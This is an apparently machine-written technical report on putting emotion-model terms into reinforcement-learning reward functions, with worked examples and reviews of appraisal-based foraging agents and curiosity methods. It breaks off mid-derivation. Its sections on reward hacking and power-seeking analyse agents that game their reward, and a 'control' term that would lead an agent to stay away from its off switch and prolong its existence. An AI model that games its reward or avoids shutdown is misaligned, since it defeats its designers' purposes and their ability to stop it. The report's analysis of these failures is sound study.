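# Emotion models in reward functions: how valence, arousal, dominance and appraisal terms shape what AI agents pursue

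## Emotion models, reward functions and what happens when they are joined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a number called reward. The agent's designer decides what earns reward. Reward usually measures progress on the task, such as points in a game or distance covered by a walking robot. Since the late 1990s, some researchers have added terms based on the psychology of emotion, so that the agent also earns reward when its situation counts as pleasant, exciting, new or under control.

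*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) sets out three motives for modelling emotion in agents. Machine-learning researchers hope that emotion will make agents learn faster, roboticists hope for machines whose state people can read and warm to, and modellers of emotion want somewhere to test their theories. In all three cases, training responds to how the affect term (the part of the reward that comes from a model of emotion) is calculated, not to its psychological name. A term called "control", for example, can reward an agent for staying where it has often been or for keeping many options open, and these two rewards produce very different agents.

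### A learning agent with two states

Suppose a cleaning robot can be in one of two states, on its charging dock or out on the floor. In each state it has two actions: stay, or move to the other place. The robot cleans when it stays on the floor, and each step of cleaning earns a reward of 1. Everything else earns 0. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. "Always stay put" is a policy, but a robot that starts on the dock would never earn a reward by following it.

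A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, cleaning forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the value of the floor under the best policy. The robot needs one step with no reward to get from the dock to the floor, so the dock has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The robot starts out knowing none of this. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action a is worth in each state s. After every step it compares that estimate with what it has just found, namely the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the state s′ where it has arrived. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

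δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the robot in s′. The algorithm then adds δ times the learning rate to the old estimate. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first step of cleaning gives an error of 1, and the estimate for cleaning rises to 0.5. The second gives an error of 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.95, and the estimate rises to 0.975. When the estimate reaches 10, the error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and the estimate stays there. Distant rewards also come to determine early choices. Leaving the dock earns nothing itself, but its estimate rises because it leads to a state with a high estimate.

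The procedure does not depend on where r comes from. Barto (2012) emphasizes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning theory takes the reward signal as given and requires only a bounded function that turns states into numbers. The function can be based on food or points, or equally on surprise, which depends on what the agent has already seen. Reward that a designer computes from the agent's own history, model or internal state is called intrinsic reward, and most emotion terms are of this kind.

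### What psychology has to offer

Dimensional theorists describe any emotional state as a point in a space with a few axes. The most relevant version here is the PAD (pleasure, arousal, dominance) model, which the psychologists Albert Mehrabian and James Russell introduced in 1974. Bakker, van der Voordt and colleagues recount in *Pleasure, arousal, dominance* (2014) that pleasure ran from extreme pain or unhappiness to extreme happiness, and arousal from sleep to frantic excitement. Dominance ran from submissiveness to a feeling of being controlling, influential and autonomous. Other writers usually call the pleasure axis valence.

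The third axis, dominance, separates states that are similar in valence and arousal. Anger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant and high in arousal. Mehrabian later placed anger at the dominant end, with power and boldness, and fear at the other end, with anxiety and loneliness.

Psychologists have nonetheless treated dominance as less important than pleasure and arousal. *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) arranges affect on a circle, with pleasure at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90 and distress at 135. A circle has only two dimensions, so the model leaves out dominance. Dominance accounted for little of the variation in people's answers in Russell's studies, and Russell came to regard it as more a thought about the situation than a feeling. Bakker and colleagues disagree. They argue that dominance belongs with action because it concerns how free or restricted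 a person is in acting. They also object to equating it with potency, an axis that Charles Osgood's group found in the 1950s using scales such as strong–weak and heavy–light. Potency in that work describes the thing being judged, while dominance describes the person reacting to it.

Some evidence supports keeping an axis of this kind. *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* reports that the meanings of emotion words in three languages took four dimensions to describe, with potency-control second in importance, after pleasantness and ahead of arousal. The axis therefore probably describes how people talk about emotion. But psychologists have not settled whether dominance is a feeling, a belief or a freedom to act, so a designer who wants a dominance term still has to decide which of these it stands for.

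Appraisal theorists begin earlier in the process, with the judgements that give rise to an emotion. An appraisal detects and assesses what a situation means for a person's well-being, in the definition of Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*. Most of these theories share a core of variables:

- goal relevance: does the event bear on anything the person cares about?
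- goal congruence: does it help or hinder?
- certainty: how sure is the person of what is happening?
- agency: who or what caused it?
- coping potential, which some theorists call control or power: can the person deal with it?

Only some theorists include novelty among the appraisals. One example of appraisal is a woman who cannot sleep (a hindrance), blames her neighbour (agency) and does not know whether she can do anything about it (uncertain control). Richard Lazarus, a founder of appraisal theory, held that an event produces fear when it is relevant, harmful to one's goals and hard to cope with.

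Because the emotion depends on the judgement, the same event can produce different emotions in different people. Klaus Scherer asked more than 3,000 working adults in several countries to imagine overhearing two friends saying unpleasant things about them at a party. They said how they would feel by choosing one or more answers from a fixed list. Scherer and Moors (2018) report in *The Emotion Process* that 42.8 per cent chose anger, 38.3 per cent sadness, 14.2 per cent good humour and 0.7 per cent fear. Answers chosen from a list about an imagined scene are no guide to what people feel at real parties, but they do show that the event alone does little to determine the emotion.

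Several of the reward terms in later sections derive from coping potential. *Levels of Valence* lists its three components in Scherer's theory: the general controllability of the event, the person's own power to influence it, and the possibility of adjusting to it. Control and power can differ. According to *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task*, fear goes with high control and low power, meaning that somebody could change the outcome but the fearful person lacks the means. Sadness goes with low control and low power, and anger with high control and high power. These distinctions would matter more in a reward function than in a questionnaire, because rewarding power and rewarding adjustment would encourage different behavior. An agent can raise its power by acquiring means, and it can raise its ability to adjust by coming to need very little.

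### Where emotion can enter an agent

Moerland and colleagues gathered 52 papers and sorted them partly by how each program uses an emotion after computing it. They found five uses.

Emotion can change the reward, or it can become part of the state. The social robot Maggie, for example, learns separate action values for states that include fear. Emotion can also tune the settings of the learning algorithm. In one system, fear lowers the discount factor, so future rewards count for less. Emotion can steer the choice of action too, as in work by Joost Broekens, where valence sets the balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones. Finally, emotion can serve only as a display for the people around the agent, without affecting its learning or behaviour. Several researchers derive joy and distress for this purpose from the temporal-difference error, which is positive when things go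 better than estimated and negative when they go worse.

This report focuses on adding emotion to the reward because an extra reward term changes the problem the robot is solving, and therefore which policy is best. A robot with fear in its state description, or with a mood that makes it explore, still tries to maximize task reward, and with enough learning it can arrive at the same policy as a robot without emotions. Tying emotion to the discount factor is an exception, because that changes how much future rewards count.

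All the reward-route agents in the survey share one form, a plain sum:

r = task reward + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Each e is an affect term, and each w is a weight that sets how much it counts. One example is a recency term of the kind that Moerland and colleagues quote, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent was last in a state. Returning to a place after ten steps scores 0.9, and staying put scores 0. If the cleaning robot's reward includes this term with a weight of 4, the robot can shuttle between dock and floor, returning to each after two steps, and earn 4 × 0.5 = 2 a step. This is twice what cleaning earns, so the best policy under the new reward never cleans, even though the designer only wanted to keep the robot from getting stuck in one spot.

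A smaller weight would do less damage, and in published experiments the terms have mostly helped. In their survey, Moerland and colleagues report agents that collected more reward on average, learned faster or hit fewer obstacles than agents without emotions. But the evidence is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because most teams built their own small test worlds and the survey found no case of one team reproducing another's emotional test scenario. Two of the best-known appraisal agents also had an estimate of the distance to the goal that the agents without emotions lacked, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra information. Moerland and colleagues also found that different teams had turned the single idea of control into quite different formulas, and they call translating such concepts into mathematics a fundamental challenge for the field.

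### From describing a feeling to pursuing a number

When a psychologist records how dominant someone feels, the rating describes that person, and any later change is new information. Nobody is trying to raise it. Once the same quantity enters a reward function, raising it becomes a goal, because training reinforces any behaviour available to the agent that does so.

Some psychologists would not find it odd to combine emotion models with reward functions. Edmund Rolls sees emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, and *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* similarly treats appraisal as a judgement of whether something will be worked for or avoided. On this view, emotion already belongs with reward. The argument is persuasive for valence, because people generally work for what is pleasant. It is much weaker for the other quantities. Terror and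 delight both involve high arousal, but people flee terror and seek out delight. The dominance scale measures how controlling or controlled someone feels, not how much control they would choose to have.

There is also a mismatch in mathematical form between reward functions and much of what psychologists have found about arousal. Barto stresses that reinforcement learning maximises and does not seek equilibrium. He compares this with the difference between looking for the best-tasting wine, where in principle the search never ends, and looking for a particular web site, where it ends once the site is found. Daniel Berlyne and others, by contrast, held that animals and people prefer a moderate level of stimulation, with boredom below it and confusion or fright above. A reward of w × arousal, with w positive, always rises with arousal. A designer who wants the agent to prefer a moderate level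 has to write a set point into the formula, for instance by penalising the agent for its distance from a target level. This changes the agent's incentives, though the psychological label stays the same.

Appraisals bring a further difficulty, because they presuppose goals. Coping potential is a judgement about whether one can deal with an event that matters for some other reason. A person who finds that she cannot cope with her debts has learned that she should do something about them. An agent rewarded for coping potential itself can instead keep to situations it handles easily, or drift towards whatever inputs raise the estimate. The reward formula creates this incentive, but whether a real agent acts on it depends on the weight of the coping term, the task and the length of training, and can only be found out by experiment.

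None of this requires the agent to feel anything. Barto notes that standard reinforcement learning theory does not mention a feeling of pleasantness that goes with reward. A valence term is a number that goes up in situations the designer has classed as good.

### When an added term changes the best policy

Adding terms to a task reward to guide learning is an old practice called reward shaping, and it can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version of the problem. Every step subtracts 1 from the reward, a step in the right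 direction adds 3, and reaching the goal adds 100 once. A forward step and a backward step together add 1. Without discounting, a rider who circles for long enough therefore collects more reward than any rider who goes to the goal.

The computer scientists Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added terms are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state. Then let the added reward for a step from s to s′ be

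F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding this term does not change which policies are best. Adding a term of any other form may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

Suppose the cleaning robot's designer wants it to have a sense of security and decides that the dock is the secure place. The designer could write this as a bonus of 2 for every step that ends on the dock, or as a potential of 2 for the dock and 0 for the floor. With γ = 0.9, the potential subtracts 2 from the robot's reward when it leaves the dock, adds 1.8 when it returns, subtracts 0.2 for each step it stays there and adds nothing while it cleans. The total discounted reward of each plan is as follows.

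| Plan | Task reward alone | With a bonus of 2 per step on the dock | With the potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on the dock, stay there | 0 | 20 | −2 |
| Start on the dock, go out and clean | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Start on the floor, keep cleaning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Start on the floor, go to the dock and stay | 0 | 20 | 0 |

With the bonus, the robot does best to sit on its dock forever, but this depends on the bonus's size. Above 1 per step, sitting on the dock is best from either starting point, and below 0.9, cleaning is best from both. The potential-based term subtracts 2 from every plan that starts on the dock and nothing from plans that start on the floor. Because it changes all plans from the same starting point by the same amount, it cannot change which of them is best.

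The general proof is similar. When we sum the discounted shaping reward over a sequence of steps, each potential added at one step is subtracted at the next. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and a last term that shrinks to zero. An agent therefore gains nothing overall by going in a loop, although individual steps of the loop may give a positive reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

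The guarantee holds only if the potential is bounded and, in tasks that can end, has the same value at every ending, usually 0. If the value differed between endings, the agent could gain extra reward by choosing how the task ends. The potential may change during training, provided that each step uses the old version for the state the agent leaves and the new version for the state it reaches. Many affect terms depend on what the agent has seen or learned so far, not just on the current state. In such cases, Bahrpeyma warns, the guarantee may apply only to an enlarged problem whose state includes the learner's history or internals, not to the original task.

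A potential-based term doesn't alter the best policy, but it does change how the agent learns it. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for simple Q-learning with a table of estimates, adding the term has the same effect on the updates as starting the estimates at Φ instead of 0. The term therefore acts as a first guess, which speeds up learning when it is good. If the guess is bad, its effect fades as the agent keeps learning.

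A designer who wants emotion only as a learning aid can write the emotion term as a potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This form cannot give a robot a lasting disposition, such as staying cautious or curious after it has mastered its task, unless the task reward alone would favour it. Otherwise, the term has to be able to change the best policy, and the designer must then check what it changes the policy to. Moerland and colleagues observe that appraisal terms usually enter the reward as levels, without subtracting the level at the previous step, so most of them have the same form as the dock bonus. Potential-based shaping also cannot fix a bad task reward, since it preserves the best policy for that reward, including any flaws.

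### Reward hacking and power-seeking

An agent is reward hacking when it scores highly on the reward as written but does not do what the designer wanted. The circling bicycle is the standard example, and the robot that shuttles between dock and floor is another. The agent need not deceive anyone or understand what the designer meant. Reward hacking only requires that some behavior earns a high reward without serving the designer's purpose, and that training leads the agent to that behavior.

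Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to reach many possible outcomes, including by avoiding shutdown. Suppose the robot's sense-of-control term counts the rooms it can get to. Closing a door lowers the count, and switching the robot off reduces it to zero. If the robot's actions can affect either, and the term is weighted heavily enough relative to the cleaning reward, the best policy keeps the doors open and the robot away from the switch. The same logic underlies empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent's actions have over its later states. An agent may have reason to seek power even without such a term, because options are useful for many tasks, and there are theorems on when this happens. The room-counting term also rewards power directly.

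Reward hacking and power seeking can occur separately. The robot on its dock is reward hacking, but it isn't seeking power, because it has given up most of what it could do. The room-counting robot seeks power, but it isn't reward hacking if its designer wanted a machine that preserves its own options. A paper could call either robot's reward term "control", so the label alone is weak evidence of which failure to expect.

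The first question to ask about any agent of this kind is what the program computes under the name of the emotion. The second is what the agent did when researchers ran it, in which world and against what comparison. The third is what would raise the reward without serving the purpose behind it. For the dock bonus, the program computes a location, nobody has run the robot, and sitting still would raise the reward. That last answer is a deduction from the formula. It would hold for an agent that has learned its best policy, but a briefly trained one might never learn to sit still.

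## A foraging agent rewarded for novelty, relevance, control and valence

In *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2011), Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva put four appraisals into the reward of a simulated predator. The predator moves around a small grid and earns task reward by catching prey. It perceives only part of its world, so two situations that call for different behaviour can look the same to it. At every step the program computes four numbers, mostly from what the predator has seen and learned so far:

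- Novelty, n, falls each time the predator meets the same situation again. In outline, n = λᴺ after N visits, where λ is a fixed rate.
- Relevance is higher the closer the predator is to the place it currently takes to be its goal. It equals 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance.
- Control is 1 − n.
- Valence comes from the task reward, so a pleasant situation is one that is good for catching prey.

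The agent's reward is the usual weighted sum of the task reward and these four numbers. The weights are written θ, with θn for novelty and θc for control.

The paper defines the novelty rate λ as below 1, which makes novelty fall with repetition, but gives its value in the experiments as 1.0001, which would make novelty rise. The program probably used the reciprocal, about 0.9999. Novelty would then fall very slowly, halving after about 6,900 visits to a situation.

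### Choosing a reward by its results

To choose the weights, Sequeira's group ran the predator with many different sets and kept the set with the highest fitness, their measure of how well the predator fed over its lifetime. The predator itself learns only from the weighted sum, not from fitness.

The method comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, who modelled it on evolution. Animals do not learn from their number of descendants. They learn from food, pain and play, and evolution has selected those rewards because animals that pursued them left more descendants. In the same way, a designer can search for the reward function R* that gives the highest expected fitness:

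R* = arg max E[F(h)]

Here h is the whole history of an agent that learns from reward function R in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The search compares candidate reward functions by the average fitness of the histories they produce.

Singh and colleagues argue that even when a designer wants fitness, rewarding something else can make up for real agents' short lives, limited senses and imperfect learning algorithms. Their example is a bird on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, and the bird cannot see it until it gets there. The bird learns a model and plans with it as if its present observation were all there is to know, so it keeps expecting food where it has eaten before.

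A bird rewarded only for eating got stuck in most of the 200 environments the researchers sampled. A bird that moved at random did much better. A bird rewarded both for eating and for actions it had not taken recently, using the recency term 1 − 1/c, did best, eating several orders of magnitude more than the bird rewarded only for eating. The search had given recency a large weight compared with eating, and this bird went through the corridors systematically throughout its life.

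Potential-based shaping could not have produced this result because it preserves the best policy. Given this bird's faulty model, the best policy under the eating reward was to stay stuck.

In another of their experiments, the agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes. To eat, it must open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escapes. In one condition, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The researchers evaluated 54,000 reward functions. The best one made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the agent practised before there was any food and was ready when it came. Some of the other functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, and they ate less as a result. The researchers could tell that this was reward hacking because they also counted meals.

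### What the tuned predators achieved

Sequeira's group tested the predator in four scenarios. In the prey-season scenario, the value of a catch depends on the season, which the predator cannot influence. The exploration scenario resembles the bird's corridors, with prey that turn up in different places. In the persistence scenario, a fence blocks the predator's way, and each crossing raises the number of attempts needed for the next, up to 30. In the last scenario, prey differ in how much reward they bring. The fitness figures come from 100 trials in each scenario.

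| Scenario | Tuned appraisal reward | Task reward only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey-season | 5,203.5 | 334.2 | 15.6 |
| Exploration | 1,902.2 | 135.9 | 14.0 |
| Persistence | 1,020.8 | 25.4 | 40.2 |
| Different rewards | 87,925.7 | 87,890.8 | 1.0004 |

The first three gains are very large, and the fourth is negligible. This fits Singh and colleagues' explanation of why such rewards help. When limited perception or a long wait for a reward gets the predator stuck, almost anything that gets it moving again will multiply its fitness, but the appraisals have nothing to make up for when the task reward already leads to good behaviour.

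For the same reason, the ratios are weak evidence about emotion. A stuck predator is easy to outperform, as was the bird rewarded for eating, which did worse than a bird moving at random. The comparison also favoured the appraisals. Setting all four appraisal weights to zero leaves only the task reward, so a thorough search is unlikely to end with anything worse, and the researchers tuned the weights on the same scenarios they used to report results. The predator rewarded for appraisals also had an estimate of the distance to its goal, which the other predator lacked. A fairer comparison would have used a predator with an ordinary exploration bonus and equally careful tuning.

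The experiment shows, more narrowly, that some weightings of the four terms make an agent with these limits far better at feeding itself in these small worlds than the task reward does. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2014), in *Learning by Appraising*, report the same pattern in a longer study of foraging scenarios, where the advantage was largest when the agent's perception limited it most.

### Control as familiarity

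The control term equals 1 − n, so it is highest where the predator has been most often, and it does not measure power over anything. A predator that has paced between the same two squares its whole life has an almost perfect control score. If a gate opens to the rest of the grid, stepping through it lowers that score, even though the predator now has more places to go and more prey within reach.

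The formula makes some psychological sense, because people tend to feel more in control in places they know, partly because they can predict what will happen there. But someone can know a place without being able to change it, as a prisoner may know a cell perfectly. The formula 1 − n leaves out this power, which Scherer counts as part of coping potential.

Novelty and control are also the same measurement with opposite signs, so together they contribute

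θn·n + θc·(1 − n) = θc + (θn − θc)·n

The first part, θc, is a constant that the predator earns at every step whatever it does. In a life of fixed length, it adds the same amount to every policy and so cannot affect which is best. The rest is a single reward for novelty with weight θn − θc, so one of the four named appraisals adds no new options to the search. The predator seeks out new situations if this weight is positive and prefers familiar ones if it is negative.

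The search selected a net novelty weight of −0.50 for the prey-season scenario, +0.20 for exploration and −0.16 for persistence. The signs are reasonable. Looking around helps when prey keep turning up in new places. When the predator has to push at the same fence up to 30 times before anything happens, a small reward for repetition probably keeps it at the task. These results are evidence that some tasks call for more exploration than others, but they can't show that a sense of control helps, because the experiment could not distinguish control from a dislike of novelty.

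Sequeira's predator had no control over how long it existed, but the constant would matter in a world where it could end its own life or be switched off. With positive weights, the predator would earn reward at every step, so it would have a reason to prolong its existence even if it caught nothing. Any reward that is positive at every step has this effect, which a designer can remove by subtracting a constant.

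The more serious problem with rewarding familiarity is that it can reward an agent for doing nothing useful. Suppose control has a weight of 0.5, novelty has none, and the discount factor is 0.9. On a loop so familiar that n is close to 0, the predator receives about 0.5 at each step, so circling forever is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A one-off task reward of 1 is worth at most 1, so if the predator has to choose between the two, its best policy is to keep circling.

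The agent could usually fetch the reward and come back, so the choice depends on the length of the detour. Suppose each step of the detour crosses unfamiliar squares, where control is close to 0, and the predator is back on its loop right afterwards.

| Unfamiliar steps to the prey | Control reward given up | Discounted value of the prey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.81 |

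Prey is worth catching one step off the loop but not farther away. The predator would ignore food it could easily reach because it had learned its reward function well.

Two things reduce this problem in a foraging world. First, prey keep appearing, and a route past them becomes familiar with use like any other. It then earns the same 5 for control plus the task reward, so the best long-run policy is a familiar route past the prey. The predator could still become familiar with a useless loop first, and it would then lose reward whenever it explored elsewhere. Second, familiarity builds slowly if λ is about 0.9999, since a square needs thousands of visits before its control value reaches one half. A short trial might therefore end before the predator got stuck in a loop.

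The search for weights was the main safeguard, because any set that left the predator pacing in a corner would have scored a low fitness and been rejected. In the prey-season scenario, the net weight of −0.50 is as strong a preference for familiarity as in the example, yet the other terms still directed the predator towards prey, and it reached more than 15 times the fitness of its rival. When Sequeira's group rewarded the predator for control alone, it did poorly, as expected, because that reward doesn't distinguish a loop with prey on it from a loop without.

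This safeguard comes from the search, not the reward itself. It covers only the scenarios, learning algorithm and lifespan that the designers tried. If the same predator lived ten times as long, familiarity would have time to build up much further, and weights that were harmless in the trials might cause harm. The search also needs a fitness measure that the designers can trust. Counting captured prey is easy, but for an agent that is supposed to be helpful or careful, a fitness measure may be as hard to write down as the reward.

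### Novelty and the noisy television

A positive weight on novelty brings the opposite risk. An agent rewarded for encountering the unexpected can get stuck watching something unpredictable that it can't learn from, such as television static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared almost as soon as artificial curiosity did. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors, and found in the same year that randomness in the environment would attract such an agent.

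The best-known demonstration is by Yuri Burda and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They tested a method that was expected to resist noise because it is designed to predict only features that the agent can affect. An agent using it should ignore leaves moving in the wind, for example. Burda's group put a television in the agent's world and gave the agent a remote control. The agent could now change the picture but still couldn't predict it, so the method did not filter it out. This result led the group to develop random network distillation, which rewards an agent for observations that its network has not yet learned to handle.

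That method is vulnerable too. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a maze of four rooms, one of which adds a random number from 0 to 11 to the agent's observation at each step. An agent rewarded through random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that learned to reach goals without a novelty reward. The noise reduced success rates moderately, by about 11 per cent for the novelty-seeking agent and 8 per cent for the other.

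In harder tasks the effect can be far worse. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) compared seven exploration rewards on three tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the layout changes every episode and the agent has to use objects in the right order. Several methods did well without noise. After the researchers added a distractor that responded unpredictably to the agent's actions, five of the seven, including one that had been the best on a task without noise, fell to almost no successes on all three tasks.

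The two methods that withstood the noise both train a group of predictors on the same experience and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. In a place the agent has barely explored, the predictions differ. In front of a noisy television, the predictors all learn to predict the average picture, so they make the same errors and the agent gets no reward. Noise did less harm in a button puzzle, where random network distillation kept most of its performance with the distractor present.

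Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for improvement in its predictions. Roughly, the reward at each step is

r = expected error of the previous model − error of the current model

If the agent is learning something, its prediction error falls and the reward is positive. Static is as hard to predict after an update as before it, so the expected reward is zero. The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's first answer to the problem. Hou and colleagues also cite evidence that people track their own progress when they explore. Their agent covered more of a three-dimensional maze than competing agents and scored higher on Atari games with added noise.

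Sequeira's predator measures novelty by counting visits rather than by predicting. Suppose a square on its grid contained a screen that could show 12 pictures, and the predator could perceive them. The program would treat the square as 12 situations, each with its own count, so the square would stay novel for about 12 times as many visits. The predator would waste time there, but the novelty would eventually wear off. If the screen never showed the same picture twice, every visit would count as the first, and the novelty would never wear off. In the prey-season and persistence scenarios, where the net weight on novelty is negative, this second screen would repel the predator, because its pictures would never become familiar.

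Appraisal theory offers a remedy, because it holds that people who notice something new also judge whether it matters, and soon stop attending to static irrelevant to their goals. The predator's reward adds novelty and relevance together, so a high enough score on one makes up for a zero on the other. Multiplying them would be closer to the psychology, but it would create a new difficulty, since an agent in an unknown world often cannot tell what is relevant until it has looked.

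### Many appraisals, one feeling

The agent in Robert Marinier and John Laird's *Emotion-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2008) combines its appraisals into a single feeling and uses that feeling as its reward, whereas Sequeira's predator has a separate weight for each appraisal.

The agent runs on Soar, a general architecture for building programs that reason with rules. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009) describe its emotion model in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*. They chose Scherer's appraisal theory largely because it is so extensive, with 16 dimensions where most appraisal theories have six to eight. They argue that an agent has to compute much of this information anyway. It must judge what is relevant before it can decide what to attend to, and form an expectation before it can notice that something has gone wrong.

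They illustrate this with a person who has to press a button to turn off a light. The button works for several trials, until the experimenter secretly disconnects it and the light stays on. This surprises the person, who had predicted with great confidence that the light would go off. After a few more attempts the person no longer expects the button to work, so the same event is less surprising. The person may then become angry if they blame the experimenter, or ashamed if they blame themselves.

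The learning agent's reward is determined by how intense the combined feeling is and whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. This agent gets feedback at every step, while an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal gets none until it arrives. Marinier and Laird's agent learned its navigation task faster with this feedback than without it, though the appraisals probably also gave it some information about where the goal was. Marinier's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, also uses the emotional model to set the agent's learning rate and how much it explores.

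A designer can see from the predator's weights that familiarity is worth 0.5 a step. Merging the appraisals into a single feeling makes the incentives harder to see, because the value of each appraisal then depends on all the others. Suppose that progress feels pleasant, retreat feels unpleasant, and surprise strengthens either feeling. An agent might then gain by retreating in ways it fully expects and advancing in ways that surprise it, since the pleasant steps would count for more than the unpleasant ones. This is the same problem as the circling bicycle, but it would be difficult to spot in the formula. The loop is deduced from the reward's structure. It would eventually end if the agent's expectations kept up with its experience, because surprise wears off with learning.

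### Appraisals or exploration heuristics?

A sceptic can object that psychology contributes only names to these agents. Rewarding rarely visited states is a standard way to make a learning agent explore, and Richard Sutton used a recency bonus for this purpose well before the predator was created. The predator's relevance score is an estimate of the distance to a goal, which planning programs have long used. Valence is a reworking of the task reward, and control is 1 minus novelty. Singh and colleagues got very large gains from a recency bonus in a similar world without mentioning appraisal.

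Sequeira, Melo and Paiva argue that emotions are useful adaptations, and that appraisal theory is therefore a good guide to which signals a limited agent needs. They do not argue that the signals' names affect how the program runs. To test whether the theory is a good guide, they ran a study in which it had no part in choosing the signals, summarised in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2016). They used genetic programming, which breeds formulas by recombining and mutating the most successful ones. Each formula was a reward function built from basic quantities such as the number of visits to a state, the estimated value of an action or the distance to an estimated goal. Agents with different formulas hunted for prey in grid worlds, and the formulas of the fittest agents went on to the next generation.

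From the winning formulas the researchers extracted five signals:

- fitness, an estimate of the task reward for an action
- value, an estimate of its long-term worth
- advantage, which compares an action with the best one available
- predictability, the probability that an action leads to a particular state
- novelty, which entered as a negative quantity, so that it measured familiarity

They then tested combinations of the five signals in environments modelled on Pac-Man, which were much larger than the worlds in which the signals had evolved. The signals again guided the agent better than the task reward alone. This is the strongest evidence for the group's approach, because it shows that the signals are useful beyond the scenarios that produced them. But the researchers searched for new weights in the Pac-Man worlds, so only the set of signals carried over, not their weights. *Emerging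 Social Awareness*, by Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, extended the work on intrinsic rewards to worlds with several learning agents.

The signals' usefulness is better established than their link to emotion. The researchers compared the five signals with a list of appraisal dimensions only after the search had finished, and the match is a matter of interpretation. The search could only combine quantities that learning algorithms already compute, so it was always likely to return something a specialist would recognise, such as value and advantage, which are textbook quantities in reinforcement learning. The result may be evidence that evolution and machine learning have arrived at similar solutions to similar problems, or that appraisal dimensions are broad enough to fit most useful signals. To decide between these readings, someone would have to say in advance which signals appraisal theory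 rules out.

The objection is strongest for novelty and relevance, where the program computes what engineers would have used anyway. For control, the theory did have something to add, but the formula left it out. The list that Sequeira and colleagues used for their comparison includes power and coping among its main dimensions, yet none of the five evolved signals measures what an agent can bring about. Predictability comes closest, since an agent needs to know what its actions will do before it can use them purposefully. But a predator walled into a corner, where every move leaves it in the same place, can predict the result of each action perfectly and still have no control over where it ends up.

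## Agents rewarded for reducing internal drives

The predator's valence score came from the task reward, so it added little to that reward. Valence can also be based on the body's needs. Animals have to keep their temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. On this view, a situation is good if it brings those quantities closer to where they should be. A meal is pleasant to a hungry animal but unpleasant to one that has just eaten a large dinner.

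Moerland and colleagues trace much of the interest in emotional learning agents to work in the late 1990s by Cañamero and by Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam. Gadanho and Hallam's simulated robot had to find energy to survive. Its emotions depended partly on sensations such as hunger and pain. These emotions supplied its reward and determined when it reconsidered what it was doing.

### Reward as relief

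Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, gave the idea a precise form. Their simulated animal has internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose level and temperature. Each has a set point, or target level, h*. The drive D measures how far the animal is from all its set points together:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

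The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance and how different needs combine. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

rₜ = Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ

Suppose the cleaning robot's only need is battery charge, and its drive is the number of units between its charge and the set point. If the robot is 4 units short and takes in 4, it earns a reward of 4. If it takes in 6, it overshoots by 2 and earns only 4 − 2 = 2. If it loses a unit while it is short, it earns −1.

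The discounted sum of these rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁, for example, is subtracted once in full and added back once with weight γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms gives

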